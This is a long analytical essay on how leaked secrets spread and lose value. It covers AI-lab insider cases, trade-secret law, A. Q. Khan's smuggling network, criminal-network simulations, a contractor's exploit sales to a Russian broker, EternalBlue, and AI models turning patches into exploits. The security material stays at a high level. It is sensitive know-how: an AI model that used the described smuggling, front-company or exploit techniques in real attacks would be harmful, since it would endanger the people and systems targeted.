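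Judges have disagreed about whether to hold Alfozan. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. In November Chhabria, who also has this case, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for a more serious charge. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) says that a judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke the release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

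### What the law can do about memory

Ding and Alfozan both faced charges over files or recordings. The law is harder to apply to an engineer who takes only what they remember. In principle, it protects a trade secret whether the secret is memorised or written down. Ohio's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a former employee who had memorised a client list could be liable for using it, just as if he had taken a copy. Confidentiality agreements usually cover memorised information too, unless they contain a residuals clause.

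Former employees may keep their general skill and experience but not their employer's trade secrets, and courts have to decide where one ends and the other begins. If an engineer remembers the exact mixture of data that her old company used to train a model, that is specific enough for a court to forbid her to disclose it. But no court is likely to forbid her to use her sense of when a training run is about to go wrong. The law therefore protects explicit knowledge better than tacit knowledge, although someone who has received stolen documents may need the tacit kind more.

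A former employer can ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids a particular act. To get one, it must identify the secret, usually in a sealed filing, and show that misuse has happened or is likely. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal law for such lawsuits, does not let a judge stop a person from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". xAI's case against Xuechen Li would have been much weaker without its allegation that he copied its files.

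In some places, companies can avoid some of this trouble with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for a set time. The employer only has to prove that the employee took the job, not that she used a secret. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such agreements since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 it has also treated agreements signed in other states as void. Non-competes are easier to enforce in Britain, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff there away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. If an AI insight loses its value within months, a year's delay could remove much of the risk.

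The doctrine of inevitable disclosure would let a court keep someone out of a new job without a non-compete agreement. The argument is that some people, however honest, can't do their new job without drawing on their old employer's secrets. The best-known case concerned William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for sports drinks and accepted a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002, reasoning that it would impose a non-compete agreement on an employee who had never signed one. Other states are divided.

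Supporters of the doctrine can point out that a promise not to use what one knows is hard to keep and almost impossible to check. Critics reply that the doctrine punishes people for being good at their work before they have done anything wrong. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried ideas from firm to firm. If he was right, AI developers owe part of their success to the kind of leak they now fear. Slowing every move between American companies would also be a clumsy way to stop the few engineers who might help a hostile state.

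Those few are also the hardest for courts to reach. In 2019 a California court ordered XTAL, a company founded by former ASML employees, to pay ASML $845 million for stealing trade secrets. XTAL was bankrupt, and ASML later warned that a related firm in Beijing might be using its secrets. An American court can't enforce an injunction in China. American nuclear law is stricter, because a weapons designer who reveals restricted information commits a crime even if he never took a document, but it too is easiest to enforce against people who stay within reach of American courts.

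Because the law can do little once someone has left, a developer has reason to spend more on precautions while people still work there. It can tell fewer people each secret, and it can pay those who know most to stay or to wait before joining a rival. The science centres offered Russian physicists much the same bargain. Both approaches have the same weakness, because the person most willing to sell secrets may not be among those being paid.

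### What Iran still knew after the killings

Israel tried a far more extreme remedy in June 2025, when it attacked Iran and killed a group of the country's leading nuclear scientists. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had been killed, including chemists, physicists and engineers, and that the loss of the whole group had set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by years.

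Other officials were more doubtful. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CBS two weeks after the attack began that "you cannot undo the knowledge that you have". He thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialises in nuclear proliferation, expected the blueprints to survive and the next generation of doctoral students to be able to work from them.

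Zarka and Grossi were partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Iran has thousands of people who have built or run centrifuges, so killing a few senior scientists would hardly affect that skill. Far fewer people had worked on designing a weapon, most of them before 2003, and their experience would be harder to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge gives Zarka some support here, since a team that loses all its veterans at once has nobody to explain the records. But several of the dead had taught at universities in Tehran, and their students may have learned part of what they knew. Neither official was neutral, since Israel wanted to present the attack as a success and Grossi wanted Iran to let his inspectors back in.

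Earlier killings did not stop Iran's nuclear programme. Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and in November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons research before 2003, died in an ambush near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel for the attacks. Five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than it had before. Those attacks killed scientists one at a time and left colleagues to continue the work. The strikes of 2025 hit many senior people within days, so they may have done more damage to the programme than the earlier killings did. The earlier record also shows only that Iran could still enrich uranium. Nobody outside Iran can easily test whether the remaining scientists could finish a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know until they try.

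## Whether clandestine networks outlast arrests and exposure

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, and its engineers kept building from them for years after the authorities broke up the network. Designs and skills can clearly outlast the people who sold them. It is less clear whether the sellers' relationships also survive, allowing them or their replacements to supply the next customer.

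### How Khan's network worked

In the early 1970s Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. At the end of 1975 he took the centrifuge plans back to Pakistan, along with a list of the firms that supplied the parts, which was perhaps as useful as the plans. The government gave him a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His buyers, often working through front firms, ordered components and machine tools from European companies a few at a time, because a seller was less likely to question an order for one vacuum pump than one for an entire enrichment plant.

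Khan had set up this system to import parts for Pakistan, but in the 1980s he and his partners began using it for exports. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a faster model, the P-2, which left him with old machines and spare parts to sell. His suppliers already knew what a centrifuge needed and how to ship it discreetly, so a new customer could benefit from their experience as well as buy the goods.

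B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged many of the later orders, payments and shipments. Urs Tinner, one of the Swiss engineers whose files the police later seized, supervised the production of centrifuge parts at a factory in Malaysia. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a South African engineering firm built piping for Libya's planned enrichment plant. Few of these businesses needed to know what the finished plant would look like. The Malaysian company said it had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

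People still disagree about how much Pakistan's government knew. Its officials said Khan had acted on his own, but The Washington Times (2010) describes a handwritten letter from 2007 in which he said he had run the network for the government. He had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but he had also sent centrifuges abroad from a guarded state laboratory, which would have been difficult without official help. The answer matters because a government can stop an export business it controls, while police have to dismantle a private one person by person.

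### What the three customers kept

Iran, Libya and North Korea bought different things and kept very different amounts of them.

| Customer | What it received | What it still had some years after 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts from 1987; parts for about 500 machines and P-2 drawings in the mid-1990s | The drawings, trained staff and factories that made thousands of centrifuges |
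| Libya | 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more from 1997; later two P-2s, uranium gas and plans for a weapon | Very little, because it handed over the equipment and plans |
| North Korea | About two dozen P-1s and P-2s, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf | Its own version of the P-2 and a plant full of them |

Libya had also ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, and this order led to the network's exposure. American and British intelligence agencies had known since 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. Montgomery writes that the agencies had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow one consignment from the factory onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The United States had the ship stopped in October 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, received a pardon and spent five years under house arrest.

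The agencies learned more about the network by watching it than they would have by making arrests in 2000. But Libya received its weapon plans around the end of 2001, while the agencies were watching. When searchers later seized the ship's cargo, they overlooked one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004 and was reported by the Libyans themselves.

### Rings or a hub

In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba of Stanford University warned that the next networks might not need someone like Khan. States with limited industry could each trade what they did best, such as North Korean missiles for Pakistani centrifuges. Braun and Chyba called such a group a proliferation ring. As its members learned to make more of the parts themselves, they would buy less from advanced economies, and those countries' export controls would lose much of their effect.

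Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, replied that the existing networks looked more like a wheel, with Pakistan at the hub and the customers on separate spokes. He found that outside help had not significantly shortened the programmes of Iran, Libya and North Korea. The three countries lacked tacit knowledge, so they still depended on the hub and could offer one another little. He recommended pressing hub states with economic and diplomatic benefits, credible threats and clear limits, and argued against trying to overthrow their governments.

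The shape of a network affects what an arrest can achieve. If one supplier serves three customers who never deal with one another, shutting down the supplier cuts off all three. If the same four parties trade in a ring, each dealing with two of the others, the other three stay connected after any one is removed. But a connection is useful only if someone has something worth passing along it, and three centrifuge buyers who can't make their machines work would gain little from meeting.

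### Libya, Iran and North Korea after 2004

Libya fits Montgomery's account well. It bought complete machines and spent heavily, but by its own account it had enriched no uranium by the time it gave up the programme, six years after the first delivery. Missing skill may not be the only reason, because Libya's leaders may not have pushed the work very hard. Montgomery suggests in his later essay that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

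Iran's enrichment programme moved slowly but continued after Khan went out of business in 2004. Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 and announced in April 2006, almost nineteen years later, that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Khan said that Iran and Libya had lacked the factories, trained staff and know-how, though he also had an interest in making his sales look harmless. By 2015, when it signed an agreement limiting its nuclear programme, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in place, most of them descended from the P-1. It also had help from outside the network, including from the explosives expert Danilenko, so its progress was not due only to what Khan sold. Pressure on Pakistan may have deprived Iran of better machines and advice, but it came too late to remove the capability Iran already had.

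North Korea made better use of its purchase. It based its programme on the P-2, the better of the two designs, and moved quickly to make the parts at home. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Montgomery points out that the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not hasten it. He accepts that the centrifuges have since helped North Korea make more weapons. Since the country already had a few bombs, it probably bought centrifuges mainly to be able to make many more.

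There is also some evidence for rings. American officials concluded in 2005 that uranium gas found in Libya had come from North Korea. According to press reports, it had gone through Pakistan, which would make it a sale through the hub, but a customer had still become a supplier. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later judged had very likely been a reactor. Syria denied this. American intelligence officials said North Korea had helped to build it. If they were right, North Korea needed neither Khan nor Pakistan for this sale. It was selling reactor technology, in which it had decades of experience, so the case fits Montgomery's view that a supplier needs skill as well as contacts.

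Pressing the hubs, as he advised, worked better on Pakistan than it would have on North Korea. Pakistan wanted American aid and a good relationship with Washington, and it could disown Khan without giving up its own weapons. North Korea was already under sanctions and had far less to lose. So when a customer learns enough to become a supplier, the pressure that closed the original hub may not stop the trade.

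In 2025, Montgomery went further and called the spread of Khan's centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation. He argues that the network burdened its buyers with a difficult design, and that because it sold similar machines to everyone, intelligence agencies learned which parts to look for. The network's discovery exposed several governments' plans at once. Knowledge of the machines also helped those who sabotaged Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer worm.

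Montgomery was judging a thesis he had defended for twenty years. His conclusion also depends on what the buyers would have done without Khan's network. If Iran would have designed a simple centrifuge of its own in the late 1980s, buying Khan's probably delayed it by years. If Iran would have had no enrichment programme, the network gave it one, though slowly. Kemp's study of small centrifuge teams shows that Iran could have designed its own centrifuge, but not that its leaders would have chosen to do so without an offer from Khan.

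### The associates whom nobody prosecuted

In 2007 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, published *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier on Khan's network. Mark Fitzpatrick, the former American diplomat who later commented on the strikes against Iran, edited it. The dossier reported that some of Khan's associates appeared to have escaped police attention, and warned that they might return to the business after lying low. It did not claim that they had done so.

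Three years later, The Washington Times put the number of associates who had not been prosecuted at between 50 and 100. Some had broken no law where they worked, because Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had only recently adopted export-control laws. Officials also feared that prosecutions would drive others into hiding or expose intelligence sources. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms-control official when the network was broken up, told the newspaper that "you can't prosecute everyone, even if you wanted to". American agencies instead put the associates on watch lists and kept the most dangerous under human and electronic surveillance.

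The newspaper reported that agents from Brazil, Burma, Iran, Nigeria, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had tried to bring some of these people out of retirement. It cited two American intelligence officials and others who had read seven months of reports. One official said some of the agents might have been acting without their governments' approval. Another said colleagues disputed whether governments had approached the former members at all. A classified analysis circulated that month confirmed that there was new intelligence about recruitment, but did not conclude that the network was active again.

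An approach also falls far short of a working supply chain. Iran, North Korea and Brazil already had centrifuges in 2010 and might have wanted advice on improving them. Burma, Nigeria, Sudan and Syria have no publicly known enrichment plants, so any recruitment there has not led to a visible programme, though it could have led to a small research effort or to help with missiles or purchasing. The surveillance is evidence that former members were still worth approaching, but also that anyone who approached them risked being noticed by the agencies watching them, which made them less attractive partners than before 2003.

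Albright told the newspaper that the people in the second and third tiers of the network "don't know any other business". That is a good reason to expect some of them to return to smuggling, though not necessarily of centrifuges. A trader who knows how to disguise an order for special steel can also disguise one for aircraft parts, with less risk of attracting the attention of an intelligence agency.

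A state that still wants the goods can also build a new network with different people. In January 2020 American prosecutors charged five men with running front companies that bought American products for Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. They alleged 38 exports between 2014 and 2019, involving 29 American suppliers. The case suggests that Pakistan's demand for foreign parts outlasted Khan's old partners, and that others could easily learn to buy through front companies. It does not show that the old partners had returned.

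Exposure without arrest can have even less effect. The United States imposed sanctions in 2006 on the company of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman whom it accused of supplying Iran's missile programme. In 2014 federal prosecutors alleged that he had kept trading through front companies and had made more than 165 dollar transactions after the sanctions. He remained in China, where American police could not arrest him. The allegations have not been tested at trial, but they fit a pattern. Publicity makes honest banks and suppliers avoid a smuggler, but it has little effect when they can't tell that he is behind a new company.

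### Simulating arrests in a cannabis network

Researchers can test different arrests on a simulated network, which historians can't do with the Khan case. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot used Dutch police intelligence about people who grew and sold cannabis. They recorded who had worked with whom and what each person contributed, since a plantation needs people to supply cuttings, find a building, wire it up and sell the crop.

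They then removed people from the simulated network, either at random or by one of several targeted strategies. These targeted people with the most contacts, go-betweens who connected many others, or people whose skills the production chain needed. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) describes three ways the simulation chose a replacement after each removal: at random from the suitable candidates, by how close the candidate already was to the people who needed him, or by how many contacts he had.

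The review *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) reports that every strategy to disrupt the network was at best unsuccessful and at worst made it more efficient, meaning that members needed fewer introductions on average to reach one another. For example, a grower may know an electrician only through two middlemen. If police arrest one of the middlemen, the grower has to find another route to the skill he needs and may end up dealing with an electrician directly, so that the next job takes one conversation instead of three.

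Duijn and colleagues noted that the tighter connections behind this efficiency also make a network less secure, because each member knows more people he could betray. Repeated arrests might therefore eventually work by forcing members into the open, even if the first few seem to make matters worse. The simulation also suggested that police do best when they act early, before the network has organised. *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015) reached a similar result with a different model, in which a gang recruits new members beneath a single leader. When recruitment was fast, the police either caught the leader early or never caught him.

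*Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (2022) simulated removing members from two real Mafia networks and found that removing the best-connected members did more damage than removing people at random. This is compatible with the previous result because the simulation left out the search for replacements, which the paper lists as future work. Arresting the right people can break a network at first, but the network can repair itself afterwards if it has anyone to recruit.

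All these models depend on incomplete records. Police files cover people officers already suspect, so they may miss a quiet financier and make a talkative small dealer look like a hub. *Garbage in Garbage out* (2025) warns that criminal data are often flawed because of how agencies collect, manage and interpret them. The models also rely on assumptions about how criminals replace lost partners. A real criminal whose partner has gone to prison may decide to stop, or may approach someone who turns out to be an informer.

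Cannabis growing differs from nuclear smuggling mainly in how many people can do each job. Suppose each suitable candidate has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to join. The chance that at least one agrees is about 88 per cent with 20 candidates for a role, but only 19 per cent with two. The southern Netherlands has many electricians, and Dubai has many traders who could have done much of Tahir's work. Very few people outside a government programme could have replaced Khan, who had tested designs, a laboratory full of staff and the apparent protection of a state. The Dutch result therefore applies better to the middlemen than to the hub, and is consistent with Montgomery's argument that closing the hub can work.

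### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Software lacks most of the obstacles that slowed Khan's customers. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program or device to get past its protections. The most valuable exploits, known as zero-days, use flaws the manufacturer has not yet discovered. Some companies develop exploits for governments that want to spy on phones and computers. Others are brokers that buy exploits from whoever finds them and resell them.

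Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. According to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025), he then joined a private firm that became part of Trenchant, the exploit business of the American defence contractor L3Harris. He rose to be its general manager.

His own part in the theft is well established because he admitted it. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he confessed in his plea agreement to stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The company had intended them only for the US government and selected allies. He put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

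According to a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, the contracts were worth up to $4 million and Williams received $1.3 million. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft. La Nouvelle Tribune's *USA* (2026) reports that Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its products had leaked, and put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. An employer investigating a leak has to keep the inquiry away from everyone who had access, including the managers it would normally trust to run it.

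The contracts also provided for regular payments in return for continuing support. The broker was therefore buying help from someone who knew the products, which most recipients of stolen documents lack. That relationship was worth more to the broker than a single delivery. The seller's arrest ended the help but did not return the code.

The plea documents did not name the broker. The US Treasury identified it as the Russian firm Operation Zero in February 2026, when it imposed sanctions on the firm and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports the department's claim that the firm resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Treasury did not identify the user, and no court has tested the claim. The firm advertises to the Russian government, among others, which makes a Russian state buyer plausible but does not prove that one bought these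 eight components.

The Treasury also imposed sanctions on a man it suspects of belonging to the ransomware gang Trickbot, who allegedly worked with Operation Zero. According to the State Department's account in SecurityWeek, Zelenyuk had set up a second company in the United Arab Emirates to get round American sanctions. If so, the broker had prepared for exposure much as Li Fangwei had, by having a company ready in another country.

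### Whether the stolen tools reached criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a collection of 23 iPhone exploits that spread to several users within a year. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same tools against people in Ukraine. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the full kit on many fake financial websites and were using it to steal cryptocurrency from any visitor with a vulnerable phone.

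This sequence is good evidence that advanced exploits spread to other users, because Google recovered the same code at each stage. It doesn't show who sold what to whom. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

Evidence of varying quality connects Coruna to Williams's former employer. Researchers told Nextgov that the kit may have begun as an American product (*Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*, 2026). Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it, in a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Both knew the company's iPhone tools but were anonymous. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with that of an earlier spying campaign against iPhones, Operation Triangulation, and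 was confident that the same author had written the core exploits in both. This comparison is evidence about who made the kit, but it does not show how the kit got out.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that Coruna was among the tools Williams sold. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, thinks Williams seems to be the source, but describes TechCrunch's account of the leak as speculation. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* also notes that the route is unclear. The timing fits, since Williams was selling to a Russian broker before a suspected Russian group was found with the kit. But the surveillance company's customer also had it and could have resold or lost it. Another insider could have taken it, or an intruder could have copied it from any of its users. Williams's link to a Russian broker is confirmed, but the resale to an unnamed user is an official allegation,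 and his link to Coruna is a reasonable suspicion.

The kit's later users did not seem to need its makers, whoever supplied it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found extensive explanatory notes in the code, written in fluent English. The criminals had attached their own program for stealing cryptocurrency, with messages in Chinese and some comments that an AI model may have written. They could swap in that program without understanding every exploit in the kit, much as someone with stolen model weights can retrain a model without knowing how its developer made it. Khan's customers had no such shortcut, because each had to make or assemble thousands of working machines.

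Apple has closed the flaws that Coruna used, so the kit fails against an up-to-date iPhone. The suspected Russian group has since moved on to DarkSword, a different set of exploits for newer versions of the iPhone's software. Google Threat Intelligence Group found several unrelated groups using DarkSword as well, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. How the suspected Russian group obtained it is not public. If the group bought DarkSword from a broker, it still had access to sellers after the tool that first drew attention to it stopped working on updated iPhones.

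## How quickly leaked knowledge loses its value

Apple's updates made the Coruna kit useless against current iPhones, although its holders had forgotten nothing about it. Leaked knowledge can lose its value when defenders adapt like this, when its holders forget how to use it, or when others catch up with them. These processes run at very different speeds, and different measures affect them. A government can speed up forgetting by keeping a recipient's team from working, but flaws in phones remain until the manufacturer repairs them, and those repairs do not make a stolen AI training method out of date.

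### How organisations forget

Economists have long known that factories work faster as they gain experience. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a more recent line of research on whether they also lose that experience, for example when a recession slows production. Economists call this organisational forgetting and disagree about how much it matters. A simple model assumes that an organisation keeps a fixed share of its know-how from one period to the next:

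K(t) = K0 × r^t

K0 is the know-how at the start, r is the share retained in each period, and t is the number of periods since practice stopped.

*Learning and Forgetting* (2000), by the economist Lanier Benkard, estimates r from Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. Benkard found that the labour needed for each aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, which should not happen if a factory never loses experience. His estimates imply that Lockheed kept about 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, or about 61 per cent over a year.

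Suppose a firm hires a team with 100 units of know-how and then runs out of money, so the team stops work. If r is 0.61 a year, 61 units remain after one year, 37 after two and 8 after five. Half the know-how is gone after about 17 months.

The team's output would fall more slowly than its know-how. An old rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per aircraft by about 20 per cent. By that rule, a factory with 61 per cent of its former experience needs about 17 per cent more labour per aircraft, and one with 8 per cent needs a little over twice as much. Even the second factory can still build aircraft, though at a higher cost. A weapons team may fare worse, because some mistakes ruin the product.

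Evidence from a factory is an imperfect guide to leaks for other reasons too. Lockheed built the same kind of aircraft hundreds of times, while a recipient of leaked knowledge may need to do something difficult only once. Lockheed also never stopped production completely during the slump, so the estimate is weak evidence about a team that disperses. Benkard found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next, which makes it hard to separate forgetting from a change in the task.

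The rate is uncertain. In 1990 Linda Argote and colleagues studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Their estimates implied that a yard that stopped work would keep only about 3 per cent of its experience after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used records from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting in the same industry. The choice of rate makes a large difference over several years. If r were 0.9, the idle team would still have 59 units after five years, compared with 8 under Benkard's estimate.

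If half of the team's know-how is in manuals that a newcomer can follow, that half does not fade, and the team still has about 54 units after five years. The formula therefore applies best to tacit knowledge. It hardly applies to model weights, since a stored file produces the same outputs five years later for anyone who can still run it.

### Iraq's nuclear scientists after 1991

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, after the Gulf War. It concluded that Iraq's ability to restart the programme had "progressively decayed" from then on, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to revive it.

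The decline happened even though the regime tried to prevent it. Iraq ordered officials to hide and preserve nuclear documents, and stopped scientists from leaving their jobs or the country. In the late 1990s it gave many of them large pay rises and funded university research to preserve technical knowledge. The papers and centrifuge parts that Obeidi had buried also survived. Most of the scientists stayed but had little chance to practise what they knew, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that weapons skill depends on continued work.

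The finding supports the formula's general direction but gives no value for r. Investigators could not time the scientists building a centrifuge, so they relied on documents and on interviews with people who had good reason to play down what they could still do. Inspectors had also destroyed equipment, and sanctions made replacements hard to buy, so Iraq lost much more than skill. If those restrictions had ended in 1995, the same people might have recovered much of their ability within a few years.

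### Fogbank

The United States lost the knowledge needed to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in several of its nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until the late 1980s. The government needed more when it decided to refurbish one of these warheads, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

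The government built a new plant and tried to repeat the old method. The difficulties added $69 million to the cost and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. An article in a Los Alamos journal later explained one of the main problems. The old raw material had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their notes might have left it out.

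A stolen recipe can fail even if nothing has been forgotten. It works at the developer's plant partly because of conditions nobody thought to write down, and it may fail when the thief buys cleaner materials or uses newer machines. An AI training recipe could depend on similar accidents, such as an old filtering program that happens to remove harmful data.

Fogbank is also evidence that lost skill is not a permanent barrier. The United States eventually made the material again, with scarce records and hardly any of the original staff. It had money, modern instruments and samples of the old material to compare with its own. A state with a leaked sample or a detailed record of results could use the same approach, although it would probably take longer.

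### How long an unknown flaw stays unknown

An exploit can stop working the day the software's maker fixes the flaw it uses, however well its holder remembers it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how long that takes. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers.

The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after a researcher first found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. The share was below 1 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

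Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last, though they warned that their sample may have been too small to detect one. A company that loses a collection of exploits therefore can't tell from the code which will expire first. Some never expire, because they use flaws in products whose makers no longer issue updates. The study calls these flaws "immortal" because they remain for as long as anyone uses the product.

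These figures come from exploits whose owners had kept them secret, and leaked exploits may not last as long. A company that notices a theft can tell the software's maker, which may have a fix ready within weeks. Each new user also gives victims another chance to notice an attack and recover the code. In the RAND data, exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The study does not establish why, but wider circulation is a plausible reason, so 6.9 years is probably too long an estimate for most stolen exploits.

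Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study was based on 207 exploits that may be unusual, and that it counts only flaws that became public. The count misses anyone who finds a flaw and uses it secretly. A stolen exploit may therefore lose its exclusive advantage well before it stops working, if another intelligence agency has found the same flaw and kept quiet.

AI has probably shortened these lifetimes in software with active maintainers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that the company used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search the Firefox browser for flaws, then fixed 271 in a single release. An earlier search with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla argues that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now find them all. Finding 271 does not show how many are left, and few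 organisations have a team that can fix that many at once. But someone who steals an exploit for a major browser in 2026 has less reason to expect the flaw to last seven years than someone who stole one in 2016.

### EternalBlue and the machines nobody updated

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to former officials quoted by The Washington Post, the NSA used it for more than five years, then warned Microsoft after learning that it had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to use.

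On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The infected organisations were running Windows computers that lacked the patch or were too old to receive it. In June the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. NotPetya also spread in other ways, so EternalBlue was responsible for only part of the damage.

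The holders of the stolen code lost their exclusive advantage when they published it, but the worst harm came afterwards, because publication gave the exploit to people who could not have made one themselves. The date by which most users have installed the patch is a better guide to when the danger will fall than the patch's release date.

Patches also give attackers information, because comparing the old and new versions of a program can reveal the flaw that was fixed. This used to require scarce specialists. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a similar test from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox fixes into working exploits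 for roughly $1,000 each before users had received the updates. A developer is still right to report a stolen exploit to the software's maker, but users now have less time to install the patch.

### Leaks that no patch can answer

A company can change a stolen password in minutes. It can release a patch for a leaked exploit in weeks, even if some customers take years to install it. In both cases, the defender controls something the leaked knowledge depends on.

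A leaked nuclear weapon design will work as well in thirty years as it does today, because the physics it depends on won't change. Governments can still restrict the materials and watch for people buying them. For some biological agents, a vaccine can reduce the harm that leaked know-how might do, but it takes time to develop and people have to accept it.

Stolen AI weights lose their value more slowly than an exploit but faster than a bomb design. The developer can't alter the stolen copy, but defenders can change the targets, so the weights can lose most of their value for one crime while remaining useful for another. A thief who uses the model to look for flaws in Firefox will find fewer after Mozilla has repaired several hundred. If he uses it to write fraudulent messages in perfect Portuguese, no software update will make them less convincing, so banks have to check payments more carefully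 or teach customers to be suspicious.

Once a rival has a better way to train models, the developer has nothing to repair that would make the method useless, and can only respond by finding an even better one.

### When anyone can download an equal

A stolen model keeps its capability, but the thief's advantage shrinks as other people get equally good models. It is most useful to compare the stolen model with open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model still supervises its paying customers.

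Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. In May 2026, it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January, or about eight points on the index, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. UK AISI tested models on 70 short exercises and on longer attacks against simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short exercises, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In the longest attack, it got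 as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than exercises.

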